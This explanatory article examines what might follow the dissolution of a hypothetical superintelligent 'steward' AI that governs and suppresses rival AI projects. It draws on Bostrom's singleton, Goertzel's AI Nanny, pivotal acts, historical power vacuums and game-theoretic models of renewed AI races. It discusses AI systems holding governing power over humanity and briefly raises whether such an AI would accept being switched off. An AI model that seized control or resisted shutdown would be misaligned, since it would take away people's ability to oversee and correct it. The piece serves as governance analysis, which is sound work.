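# What happens after a superintelligent steward is dissolved: power vacuums, renewed AI races and orderly wind-down

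## The steward and the ways it can be dissolved

Since the early 2000s, writers on advanced artificial intelligence have discussed the idea that one very capable AI, or one authority with control over AI, might hold back the development of all the others. If companies and states are racing to build AI systems that are far more capable than people and could cause a catastrophe, such a guardian could stop the race and give researchers time to work out how to build these systems safely. Most of this writing is about how to create the guardian and whether anyone should, and much less of it covers how the guardian might end and what would then happen to the race, the guardian's machines and the services it ran.

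A *steward* is an AI far more capable than humans that holds governing power on humanity's behalf. No such AI exists. A steward may govern most of the world's affairs or only a small part of them, but every steward has the task of detecting and stopping attempts to build a rival AI, which is called *suppression*. *Dissolution* is the ending of the steward's governing power by any means. People may switch the steward off, its term may run out, or another AI or a human institution may take over its work. The steward's software can continue to exist after dissolution.

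Stewards can vary greatly in how much they do besides suppressing rival AIs. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, includes two extremes in its list of scenarios for life after superintelligence. Its "Gatekeeper" is a superintelligent AI that interferes only as much as necessary to prevent the creation of another. Its "Benevolent Dictator" runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people in that scenario view this as a good thing. Ending the Gatekeeper would remove a single function, while ending the Benevolent Dictator would remove most of government at once.

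### Stewards and singletons

The nearest established concept to the steward is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and territorial allocation.

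A singleton need not be an AI. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and even a moral code that everyone comes to follow because its followers favour one another. He thought the machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, acting only as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions such as security. All of these singletons can solve global coordination problems, and dangerous arms races come first on his list of such problems.

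A steward that people can lawfully dismiss fits the definition of a singleton awkwardly, because a singleton can defeat any threat to its own existence. One way to reconcile the two concepts is to treat the steward and the people who control it together as the singleton. Bostrom allowed that a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives might decide its goals, so a world assembly that commands a steward could qualify. On this reading, which is an inference from his text, the assembly survives the steward's dissolution but loses its means of enforcement. Whether a singleton still exists then depends on whether the assembly can stop a rival AI without the steward.

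Bostrom also warned that a singleton, a world order with a single agency at the top, concentrates risk. When an ordinary state fails, other states may intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform, but a singleton has no neighbours. He was writing about singletons that turn bad, but the point applies in part to one that simply ends. There would be no outside power to step in, although strong states within the order might try.

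### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The clearest early proposal for a temporary steward came from Ben Goertzel, who helped to organise the field of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which aims to build machines with abilities as broad as a person's. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) starts from a worry about the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes explosive. Goertzel thought that halting technology was impracticable, that small groups would become able to do more and more damage with less and less money and skill, and that people would lose the capacity to monitor them. He also thought a protective AI would be much easier to build than one that could be relied on to bring about a good Singularity. He made his AI Nanny temporary because of a value judgement that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology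 is undesirable.

The Nanny would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world, control of a huge number of robots, and connections to robot factories, building automation and self-driving cars. Goertzel gave it a set of preprogrammed goals. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. These could include rival AIs and many other technologies. It would strongly resist changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose, and stay open to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its instructions. It would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

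Goertzel chose the name because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then goes away. The comparison fits the Nanny's dissolution only loosely, because children who outgrow a nanny take charge of themselves, whereas under its mandate the Nanny hands control to another machine.

When asked what happens after the 200 years, a number he called somewhat arbitrary, he replied that he had "no effing idea". He said this was the whole point, because two centuries of protected research would teach people far more about what is possible. If the hard problems were still unsolved, people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control. He accepted that if researchers solved them after only 20 years, everyone would have to wait another 180, which is hard to reconcile with a mandate to hand over *within* 200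 years. He answered only "Oops" when asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

The design therefore gives people no way to end the Nanny early, except by trying to persuade it that it has misunderstood its goals. Other descriptions of the idea allow for different durations. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, the journal version of the proposal, allows for a Nanny that delays the Singularity forever or only until humanity understands it better. The wiki entry *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, distinguishes between delays that last for a set time, delays that last until set conditions are met, and permanent delays.

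When Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, brought the proposal to the discussion forum LessWrong, a commenter writing as jimrandomh asked how the Nanny could both block threatening technologies and prepare its own replacement, since the better AI would itself be a threatening technology and preparing it would take research and prototyping. Carl Shulman suggested that Goertzel probably meant to block only unauthorised or unsupervised advancement. That resolves the contradiction, but it means that some group works on the successor under licence for decades, and that group will know more than anyone else about building such an AI when the steward is dissolved.

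Richard Kennaway doubted that the steward would ever be dissolved, because temporary measures tend to stay. His example was the British income tax, which Sir Robert Peel introduced as a temporary measure in 1842. It still expires every year, and Parliament renews it every year. One tax is weak evidence about a world government, but it does illustrate that when somebody has the power to renew an expiry date, the date only prompts a recurring decision about whether to continue.

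Goertzel himself has moved away from the idea of holding AI back. In a recent interview with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said he would speed up AGI research if he could turn a dial for everyone at once, and that he prefers decentralised development. He called a benevolent, democratic world government that sets the pace of AI progress a pleasant idea for science fiction, and said geopolitics was not heading that way.

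### Why a pivotal act is different

Writers on AI safety also discuss a shorter intervention, the *pivotal act*. The phrase commonly means one decisive use of AI that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it more broadly as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry calls the term "guarded" to keep people from stretching it to cover every useful contribution. It also notes that by late 2021 researchers were using the term for good events that decisively settle a win or make one drastically more likely.

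One of Arbital's examples is a limited AI that prevents any hostile superintelligence from arising, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. Another, which involves no suppression, is an AI that scans fifty human researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they get 10,000 years per calendar year to work on making AI safe.

The best-known illustration of a pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, who wrote of an AI that could "burn all GPUs", the chips on which companies train their models. If its operators then switched that AI off, the chips would stay burnt, and anyone who wanted a rival AI would first have to replace them, as some surely would try to do. Stewardship is continuing work, such as finding and stopping forbidden training runs week after week, and its protection lasts only as long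 as somebody does that work. If the operators switched off a steward, the chips would be intact and nobody would be enforcing the ban.

The boundary blurs when a supposedly single act needs upkeep. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argued that many institutions acting separately could achieve a pivotal outcome more safely than one laboratory acting alone. His example was an "AI immune system" that combined a far more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters, which would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that somebody would have to operate the emitters, monitor every computer in the world and use force against countries that refused. Another commenter added that detecting rogue AI would take complex software that needed constant updates.

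These objections matter for dissolution even if Critch is right about the safer route. A network that must watch every computer indefinitely is a form of ongoing suppression, which can stop. An AI far more capable than humans that ran the network on humanity's behalf would be a steward. Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case, which fits this reading.

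### An invented case

The following case is invented. It fixes the facts so that different endings can be compared.

A steward has been in office for thirty years under a charter that nearly all states have signed. Three large blocs have most of the world's computing power and engineers, while many small states have little of either. The steward enforces a ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable AI models, and runs the electricity grids and disease surveillance that every country relies on. Governments have kept control of taxation, courts and armies. The member states now vote, under the charter's procedure, to end the steward's mandate, and the steward accepts the vote.

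That acceptance is a large assumption. Whether a very capable AI would let people switch it off is much debated, but the case leaves that question out because the difficulties examined here arise even when the steward cooperates fully.

The ban resembles a plan in the policy paper *The Closing Window* (2026). Under that plan, governments would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track chip production so that new chips go only there, and restrict research that would undermine the regime, including work on distributed training. Running existing AI systems would stay legal as long as none of them was catastrophically dangerous. Once a catastrophically dangerous one existed, governments would also monitor even small clusters that could run it. The invented world is in that stricter situation, since a copy of the steward in the wrong hands would surely be catastrophically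 dangerous.

States could be the enforcers instead of an AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty under which states would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, and verify compliance themselves. In the hypothetical case, the states have left verification to the steward for thirty years.

### Six kinds of ending

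The vote ends the mandate but does not determine how the steward is dissolved. The six main possibilities differ most in who continues suppression afterwards.

| Ending | What happens in the invented case | Who holds suppression afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden switch-off | Operators shut the steward down everywhere on one day | Nobody, unless a successor is already doing the work |
| Suspension | Operators halt the steward for a time and keep it ready to restart | Nobody during the pause, then the steward again |
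| Expiry | The mandate lapses on a set date or when a set condition holds | Nobody, unless the charter names a successor |
| Replacement | Another AI takes over the steward's powers | The new AI |
| Narrowing | The states remove some functions and leave the rest | The steward, if it keeps the ban; otherwise nobody, unless the states reassign it |
| Gradual transfer | Human institutions take over one function after another | The steward, then the institutions |

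Sudden switch-off is the most extreme of these because every function stops at once. In the invented case, the steward stops running the grids and disease surveillance in the same hour that it stops enforcing the ban. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, warns that shutting down an AI built into power grids, communication networks and the financial system may be impossible without disrupting civilisation. The paper also quotes the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, under which people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. With a steward that runs so many systems, the difficulty would be doing this safely.

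A suspension opens the same gap, but the prospect of the steward's return could do much to deter forbidden training runs. The steward may be able to examine records of them when it comes back. How much this deters people depends on whether they believe it will return. If restarting the steward requires a new vote that one bloc can block, a suspension may in practice be a switch-off.

If the steward expires on a fixed date, everyone knows when it will end. States can use the time to prepare a successor, and a bloc that wants to build its own AI can use it to prepare for the period after expiry. Expiry by condition removes the fixed date but requires someone to judge whether the condition holds, and each bloc will have a stake in that judgment. Goertzel's Nanny combines a deadline with a replacement, so suppression would pass from one AI to the next. His design leaves a gap only if no better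 AI is ready by the deadline, and for that case he suggests a relaunch.

Replacing the steward with another AI is dangerous during the handover, because for days or months after the old steward stops, the new one may not yet have shown that it can find a hidden data centre. Replacement also leaves humans governed by an AI, so it may do little for states that voted to end the mandate because they wanted to govern themselves.

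If states narrow the steward's powers, the order matters. If they take back the power grids and disease surveillance first, the remaining system is close to the Future of Life Institute's Gatekeeper, and the ban on rival superintelligences stays in force. If they first remove its power to suppress rivals, perhaps because one bloc finds the inspections intolerable, the grids keep running and hospitals still get outbreak warnings, but nobody monitors the data centres. The public would notice little change in daily life, so this gap is easier to overlook than the one after a switch-off.

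Gradual transfer is the only one of the six ways that by definition hands suppression to humans, but it can easily be completed on paper alone. An inspectorate may have legal authority, offices and staff and still be unable to detect a training run that the steward would have found in an afternoon. A vote can give the inspectorate authority, but humans have taken over suppression only if other states accept that authority and the inspectorate can do the work.

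## What a power vacuum is, and what history shows about removing a ruler

A *power vacuum* is a period in which some functions of authority no longer have a recognised and capable holder. One form arises if a human inspectorate takes over suppression only on paper. Political scientists mostly use the term for places that a state or an empire has stopped governing. Nobody has ever dissolved a steward, so the nearest evidence available is research on those places and on what happens when rulers die or lose power.

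### Recognised and capable

*The false peril of great power retrenchment* (Graefrath, 2024) follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining authority as the "legitimate exercise of imperative control". People obey partly because the ruler can punish them and partly because they accept the ruler's right to give orders. Because they accept it, the ruler doesn't have to watch everybody all the time. Authority can therefore collapse if the ruler loses the capability to enforce orders or if subordinates stop recognizing the ruler's right to give them.

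The toothless inspectorate is recognised but not capable. A bloc that sent its army to seize the steward's monitoring stations might be capable but not recognised, because the other blocs would turn its inspectors away and perhaps prepare to fight. In both cases, suppression would lack a proper holder.

Graefrath uses this account of authority to argue that rivals get their chance when authority collapses. He says withdrawing troops is neither necessary nor sufficient for that, contrary to the common belief in foreign policy that rivals move in whenever a great power brings its troops home. The Soviet Union had withdrawn all its troops from Romania by the summer of 1958 but kept controlling the country through local authorities, which Graefrath calls "delegating". He contrasts this with "abandoning", in which a great power gives up its troops, economic support and diplomatic influence together,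 as Britain did in India after the Second World War. Abandonment does open an area to rivals, but he adds that local states have usually resisted newcomers, which can make the area hard to take.

A power vacuum differs from three conditions that resemble it:

- **Anarchy**, in the study of international relations, is the lack of any authority above states. States live with it permanently, and it need not involve the loss of anything. Before the steward took office the world was anarchic and nobody performed suppression. After dissolution the world may be anarchic again, but by then governments have arranged their security around a ban that nobody enforces.
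- **An interregnum with agreed rules** is a gap between two holders of an office during which everyone knows who acts in the meantime and how the next holder takes over. If the charter gave a named caretaker the power and the means to inspect data centres for six months, there would be an interregnum but no vacuum.
- **A stable balance** exists when several powers hold one another in check and each knows which matters the others control. If the three blocs policed their own data centres and let the others inspect them, suppression would have three holders. A vacuum could still open at the edges, for example in a small state that buys chips and that no bloc has the right to inspect.

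### Two versions of the steward

Definitions of a power vacuum differ on whether it has to be a place. Kassab's *Power Vacuums and Global Politics* defines it as the absence of legitimate state authority over a territory. Graefrath's *Power Vacuums in Great Power Politics* (2023) defines it as the collapse of international authority, which can happen whether or not national authority collapses in the same place.

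The two definitions give different results for a steward like the Gatekeeper, which did nothing except suppress rival AIs. When the member states dissolve it, every territory on Earth still has a government, so there is no vacuum by Kassab's definition. But an authority that stood above states is gone, and nobody is suppressing rival AIs. The definition by function counts this as a vacuum confined to that one function, since courts and police work as they did the day before. That seems the better description.

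The second version of the steward, closer to the Benevolent Dictator, replaced governments and took over taxes, courts and armed forces. Dissolving it without a successor creates a power vacuum by either scholar's definition.

The two versions would probably lead to different kinds of struggle. Graefrath's dissertation examines how great powers responded to vacuums. It covers three cases in detail (the collapse of Nazi Germany's empire, Japan's empire and Britain's position in the Middle East) and more briefly assesses every vacuum he identified between 1945 and 1989. He argues that great powers compete for a vacuum when they fear that an adversary could take it and shift the balance of power. Whether they intervene with their own forces or send money and weapons to local allies depends mainly on how vital the interest is and on whether national authority has collapsed too. A bloc that feared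 a rival's AI project would surely think its vital interests were at stake when suppression ended. It could bargain with governments that survived, pay them or threaten them, but if governments had collapsed, it would have nobody to deal with and more reason to take control of sites and people itself.

The American Interest's *Vacuum Wars* (2009) makes a related distinction between two dangers of state failure. The first is humanitarian disaster, which calls for peacekeeping and state-building that countries can cooperate on. The second is competition between great powers over the spoils, which is more likely to bring large military operations and swift unilateral action. Dissolving a steward that only suppressed rivals would create this competition with almost no humanitarian disaster.

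If the steward had replaced governments, people would also have to live without a state, and that does not always lead to war. Gledhill (2017), in *When State Capacity Dissolves*, asks why some states collapse with little organised violence. His answer looks at how strong the state and society were beforehand, where "society" means associations such as religious groups, unions, clans and clubs. He describes three patterns:

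- Where both were strong, the state's collapse gives people a reason to arm and their associations give them a way to organise. Armed groups cannot tell which of the others are only defending themselves, and fighting escalates. Gledhill places Georgia in 1991–93 here.
- Where the state had crushed independent associations, few people trust one another enough to form a militia. Crime by individuals may rise, but organised fighting stays limited, as in Albania in 1991–92.
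- Where the state was already weak and tribal or religious leaders provided much of the security and justice, those leaders go on mediating disputes. Fighting breaks out but stays moderate at first, as in Yemen in 2011–13.

Gledhill illustrates each pattern with one case and does not claim that the framework explains every outcome. He also restricts it to states that collapse within a year, so it fits a sudden switch-off better than a gradual transfer. For a steward that had replaced governments, the framework suggests that the human organisations the steward had tolerated would shape what followed. If people still had local councils and courts that could settle disputes, those bodies might restrain the fighting. If they had strong associations but no experience of governing, their situation would be closer to Georgia's. A population that had depended on the steward for everything might stay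 quiet, as Albanians did, but Gledhill notes that the lack of trust behind such quiet also makes rebuilding harder.

### When a ruler dies

The best evidence on the effects of succession rules comes from European monarchies. According to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), a monarch's death was a time of insecurity for ordinary people as well as nobles, and often came with civil or international war. The insecurity ended only when a new monarch was on the throne.

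The political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied how royal successions affected the risk of civil war, using a new dataset of civil wars and the fates of monarchs in 28 states over 800 years. Opalo's *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* reproduces their summary. Comparing all years with and without a change of monarch would mislead, because a civil war can itself overthrow a king. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore used natural deaths, whose timing depends much less on politics. They found that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war. The risk was lower under primogeniture, the rule that the oldest son inherits, and wars of succession declined drastically when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

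*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) explains why it helps to know the heir in advance. If a ruler has no successor, the elite have little reason to stay loyal, because he cannot reward them after his death. If he appoints one, that person has both the means and a motive to push him aside early. Primogeniture eases this dilemma because an eldest son can usually wait to inherit. Among 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, those in states with primogeniture were deposed less often. The working-paper version adds an argument from the economist Gordon Tullock that a crown prince gives the elite a focal point, a single name they can all expect the others to settle on.

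A later book from the same research programme examined 27 monarchies. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises its finding that primogeniture went with fewer civil wars at successions, fewer coups and longer reigns. However, electing a king or passing the crown to a brother was more likely to produce an adult ready for battle. Kingdoms chose their own succession rules, so some of the difference may reflect other strengths of the kingdoms that chose primogeniture. Studying natural deaths separates the effect of a succession from the effect of a war, but it does not remove this problem.

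The trade-off between a predictable heir and an able one is more severe for the steward than it was for kings. A charter could name an inspectorate as successor decades in advance, so all three blocs would know whom to expect. But while a kingdom might survive a child on the throne because ministers could govern for him, nobody could stand in for an inspectorate that lacked the steward's abilities.

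Modern dictators usually avoid naming an heir, yet their deaths are mostly uneventful. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and the political scientist Erica Frantz argue that death in office, unlike other leadership changes, rarely opens the way to a new regime. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, they examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime was still intact through the following year in 87 percent of cases. After other kinds of exit, including coups, civil wars and foreign intervention, only 43 percent of regimes lasted a year.

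That gap does not measure the effect of how a ruler leaves. Many coups and all revolutions aim to destroy the regime, so naturally fewer regimes survive them. The rulers also differ. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report on the politics site Good Authority that autocrats who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, against seven for those who left in other ways. A ruler who lasts that long has probably built a solid system around himself. Regime survival also means only that the same group kept power, which may be bad for the people it governs.

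Even so, the 87 percent qualifies the lesson from the monarchies. An organised ruling group with offices, soldiers and a stake in the existing order can often choose a new leader without having agreed on one beforehand. In Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), an interview about how long-serving autocrats leave power, a researcher said that personalist dictatorships, built around one man, are the most likely to become unstable, but that even these survive the leader's death about 80 percent of the time. She agreed that elites have a strong incentive to keep things as they are.

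### When somebody removes the ruler

Natural deaths don't show what happens when someone removes a ruler on purpose. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) studies this by comparing successful assassination attempts with failed ones. Countries where people try to kill the leader differ from countries where nobody does, but the paper reasons that luck largely decides whether a bullet hits. Its data covers attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004, with 298 attempts and 59 successes according to Reason's *Kill Joy*. After the assassination of an autocrat, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the following year than after a failed attempt, and the moves tended to last. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts. They had little effect in democracies, according to History News Network's *Harvard economist says assassinations have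 little effect in democracies*.

These results are more consistent with those on natural deaths than they seem. An increase of 13 percentage points still leaves most autocracies without a move toward democracy, and an assassin may strike a ruler who has not yet had 16 years to entrench himself. The small effect in democracies is probably more relevant to a steward whose mandate ends by a vote, because democracies have rules for replacing a leader at any time and officials who follow them whoever wins.

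Criminal organisations are the closest of these cases to a world without an enforcer, because no court settles disputes between drug cartels. From December 2006 the Mexican government tried to weaken the cartels by capturing or killing their leaders. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) examines the removal of 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants in 73 municipalities up to December 2010. It compares homicides before and after each removal, and compares the affected municipalities with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other municipalities whose homicides had previously followed the same trend. It uses homicides of men aged 15 to 39 as a stand-in for cartel killings.

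In the six months after the loss of a leader, these homicides were 31 percent higher than before and 37 percent higher than in the synthetic control. Homicides among everyone else were 34 percent higher on both comparisons. After six months, the researchers found no significant increase in the municipality itself, but homicides in the general population were about 30 percent higher in neighbouring municipalities. Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect on the municipality where it happened.

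Few leaders fell, and the researchers could follow only 8 of the 18 cases for more than a year. Their method also cannot rule out that a military operation or turf war just before a capture caused some of the killing. Other scholars, whom they cite, argue that the government went where violence was already rising. In *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015) independently used different data on where cartels operated and also found that captures raised homicides. They found a large and sustained effect where the capture took place, so the two studies differ on how long the effect lasts. They also report that the first major drug-war operations did not themselves increase homicides, which makes the captures a more likely cause.

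*How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* argues that removing leaders should weaken criminal groups and reduce violence until the groups fragment. In a review of the research, the Mexico Violence Resource Project says that killing a leader leads to more violence than arresting one, and that how the group worked internally beforehand has an important influence on the outcome.

Calderón and colleagues offer four explanations for the increase. Members of the cartel fight over the vacant position. Rival cartels attack because their competitor is weaker. Local cells that the leader had kept in line turn to kidnapping and extortion. Cartels may also attack the state, though the researchers had too little data to test this. The first explanation doesn't apply to the dissolution of a steward that only suppressed rivals, because nobody can take a superintelligent AI's place by killing other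 contenders. The explanations about rivals and local cells apply better. The steward restrained the blocs as a cartel boss restrains his cells, and once it is gone each bloc may see a chance to gain on the others. Like the cartels, the blocs would struggle to make a binding bargain without someone to enforce it.

### Iraq in 2003

Iraq is the standard example of a country where the victor removed the ruler and then dismantled his state. After an American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein, Paul Bremer took charge of the Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupying administration. On 16 May 2003 he issued Order 1, which barred senior members of the ruling Baath party from government posts and removed all full party members from the top three layers of management in every ministry. A week later, Order 2 dissolved the armed forces and several other security bodies.

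According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, Order 2 did not dissolve the police or the Interior Ministry, and former soldiers could apply to join the new army unless Order 1 excluded them.

*US Blunders in Iraq* (2010) argues that the two orders severely undermined the occupiers' ability to keep order and run the government. They also reversed earlier judgments of the US National Security Council, over the objections of senior military and intelligence officers. Peek's *Should history rethink Paul Bremer's role in the Iraq war?* sets out the usual criticism, which blames the orders for much of the insurgency and civil war. Hundreds of thousands of young men with military training had no job and only a minimal stipend, and the purge created a group of former officials with the connections and experience to lead them.

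It is uncertain how much of the violence the orders caused. Iraq is a single case, with no comparison country where the invaders kept the army. Disorder had also begun before Bremer signed anything. An account on the history site Bunk describes fires stretching to the horizon and large-scale looting as his plane came in, with the draft orders in his briefcase. The vacuum therefore opened when the regime fell, and critics can fairly claim at most that the orders worsened it and made it harder to fill. Bremer's administration held formal authority over the whole country but lacked the capability to be a proper holder of power. It gave up two means of acquiring that capability by dismissing the army and senior officials.

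### Conditions that go with a quiet ending

Three conditions appear repeatedly in these cases. The monarchies show the value of a successor whom everyone expects. The dictatorships suggest that an intact administration can make up for the lack of one, because the people who ran the state can keep running it while they choose a leader. Iraq lost much of its administration and all of its army together, and the result points to a third condition, that soldiers and weapons remain under a command people accept. Mexican cartels lacked this condition too, since the armed men in their local cells remained after the leader had gone but no longer answered to anyone who could restrain them.

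No study has tested the three conditions together, and they probably depend on one another. For example, an heir has little power if the army ignores them. The conditions may not be necessary, since little organised violence followed when Albania's state stopped functioning. Gledhill argues that this was because people could not organise, which few would want to reproduce deliberately. The succession dilemma also applies to the first condition, because a successor that could fully replace the steward could also challenge it, or be captured by a bloc that wants the steward gone early. The charter would have to make it worthwhile for the successor to wait, as primogeniture did for eldest sons.

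### Where the comparison fails

The rulers in these studies governed through people who remained after they were gone. When a dictator dies, his ministers, generals and clerks stay in their jobs, and most of them want the system to last. A steward that replaced governments does the work of the ruler, the ministries and the clerks, so switching it off removes all of them. We can therefore infer almost nothing about that case from the 87 percent survival rate. Iraq after the two orders is a closer comparison, though even Iraq kept its police. A steward that left governments standing is more comparable to the dictators, except in suppression, because no ministry has found a hidden data centre for thirty years.

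None of these rulers had suppressed a technology either. A pretender to a medieval throne wanted an office that already existed, and the cartels fought over smuggling routes that were already profitable. After dissolution, the blocs will most want an AI as capable as the steward, which may still have to be built. If so, the first months could be calmer than in Mexico, because there would be nothing yet to seize, and governments would have time to arrange a successor. But whoever finishes first might gain an advantage that no king or cartel ever had, and might be able to make it permanent.

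Another problem is that the researchers recorded civil wars, murders and whether a regime lasted a year, and none of these measures would detect a bloc that began a secret training run in the first week. The dissolution could look as peaceful as an old dictator's natural death. Low violence afterward would be welcome, but it would be poor evidence that anyone was suppressing such projects.

Graefrath's more hopeful cases depend on being able to delay a withdrawal or reverse it, which a steward's creators might not be able to do. He finds few modern examples of great powers that delegated control and failed, and he attributes this to their caution in handing over only when they are nearly certain that the local authorities can cope. After the Second World War, American leaders wanted to bring all their troops home from Europe, but they kept them there because they judged Western Europe too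 weak to face the Soviet Union alone. The Soviet Union could withdraw from Romania knowing that its army was still close by. A steward that expires on a fixed date can't stay on when its successor turns out to be weak, or return to correct the mistake, unless its charter allows for both.

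## Why AI races might restart, and why they might not

A *renewed race* is competition, after the steward's dissolution, to be first to build an AI as capable as the steward. Few people have written about a race that begins this way, but the literature on present-day AI races supplies the parts of an argument that one would:

1. Only the steward was stopping people from building a rival AI.
2. The ability to build one survives dissolution, or people can recover it.
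3. Whoever builds one first gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.
4. Nobody can verify that the others are abstaining.
5. Each bloc therefore has reason to start at once.

The four claims above lead to the conclusion only if a bloc also thinks that racing is better for it than leaving superintelligence alone. That depends heavily on how much the bloc fears losing control of what it builds.

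### Who would still want to build one

Scholars dispute whether the largest powers are racing to superintelligence today. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. China does not, at least in public, talk or act like a country trying to build superintelligence first, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. The paper attributes much of the talk of a race to American technology companies with an interest in it. If large states can lack the ambition to win such a race now, some may also lack it after a steward is dissolved.

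Thirty years under a steward could weaken the ambition further. Rendall and colleagues note that rapid growth might ease tensions and largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict, although they also cite doubts that AI could end scarcity. A rich bloc also has more to lose from a gamble. But much of that wealth may depend on services the steward ran. If the electricity grids begin to fail, a bloc may want another AI like the steward just to restore them, and its neighbours would struggle to tell that project from a bid for power.

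Removing the steward could restart a race even if most people have lost interest, because one determined builder is enough to start one. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also point to the "unilateralist's curse", in which many actors can each take a dangerous step alone, so the least cautious of them decides whether it happens. A false belief that others are racing can also start a race. They warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story about a race takes hold. Such stories would be common in the weeks after dissolution.

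### Whether people could still do it

Breakout time, which is how long an actor would need to build a superintelligence from what it has at dissolution, could be anything from weeks to many years. The argument that races would restart holds as long as some bloc thinks it can eventually build one. A ban might have left few people who have ever trained a large model, and the steward may never have explained how it works. But people who have lived under a steward know that a superintelligence can exist, and a whole civilisation is unlikely to forget that. Before the first nuclear test, physicists couldn't be sure that a bomb would work. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely accessible hardware in the long run.

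### How much the winner would gain

Superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage only under demanding conditions. Katzke and Futerman (2024) name two in *The Manhattan Trap*. AI capability has to jump very quickly, because otherwise other states could keep up with their own projects or intervene before the gap opened. The AI must also undermine nuclear deterrence, so that the losing state can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman accept both conditions for the sake of argument, because people who want the United States to race already assume them.

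Rendall and colleagues report that some people reject the assumption that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and some analysts expect spies to steal any lead before it becomes useful. Such arguments can settle only so much, because humans speculating about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans would defeat them.

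The steward's own history would be evidence of how much power a superintelligence could give the winner of a new race. If the steward took power against armed resistance, everyone would know that a superintelligence can beat the world's militaries. In the invented case, nearly all states signed its charter, which shows that they consented but is little evidence of whether they could have resisted. Steward-era defences, such as hardened networks, might also reduce what a winner could do. But a long ban could increase the winner's advantage. Today a company or state that leads in AI has rivals close behind it, whereas the first superintelligence built after a thirty-year ban might have no comparable rival.

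### Whether the blocs could see one another abstaining

Katzke and Futerman think an attempt to build a superintelligence would be very hard to hide, because current methods would require enormous data centres that other states can observe from outside. They add that this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to do it with far less computing power. A ban that lasts for decades gives people plenty of time to work on such methods.

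Rivals can know that a project exists without knowing how far it has got. *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* presents a mathematical model of competing AI firms in which a firm's internal capabilities become observable only after a delay, when the firm deploys them. Treaty inspections could shorten the delay. How much certainty the blocs need depends on which of two games they are playing.

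### Two games

Two models from game theory matter most here. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have preferred that both held back. In a *stag hunt*, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, each side does best by holding back if the other holds back, and races only if it expects the other to race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas that produce either game, depending on what states believe. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each choose to race or to pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, a number between 0 and 1, so the loser gets nothing when the advantage is 1. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. When C is 3, states regard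 losing control as three times as bad as winning is good.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses is completely safe if it wins. A state that races moves faster but has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The better-equipped state is more likely to win, but how much its lead matters depends on technological uncertainty. When uncertainty is low, a slight lead or a little extra speed nearly decides the race.

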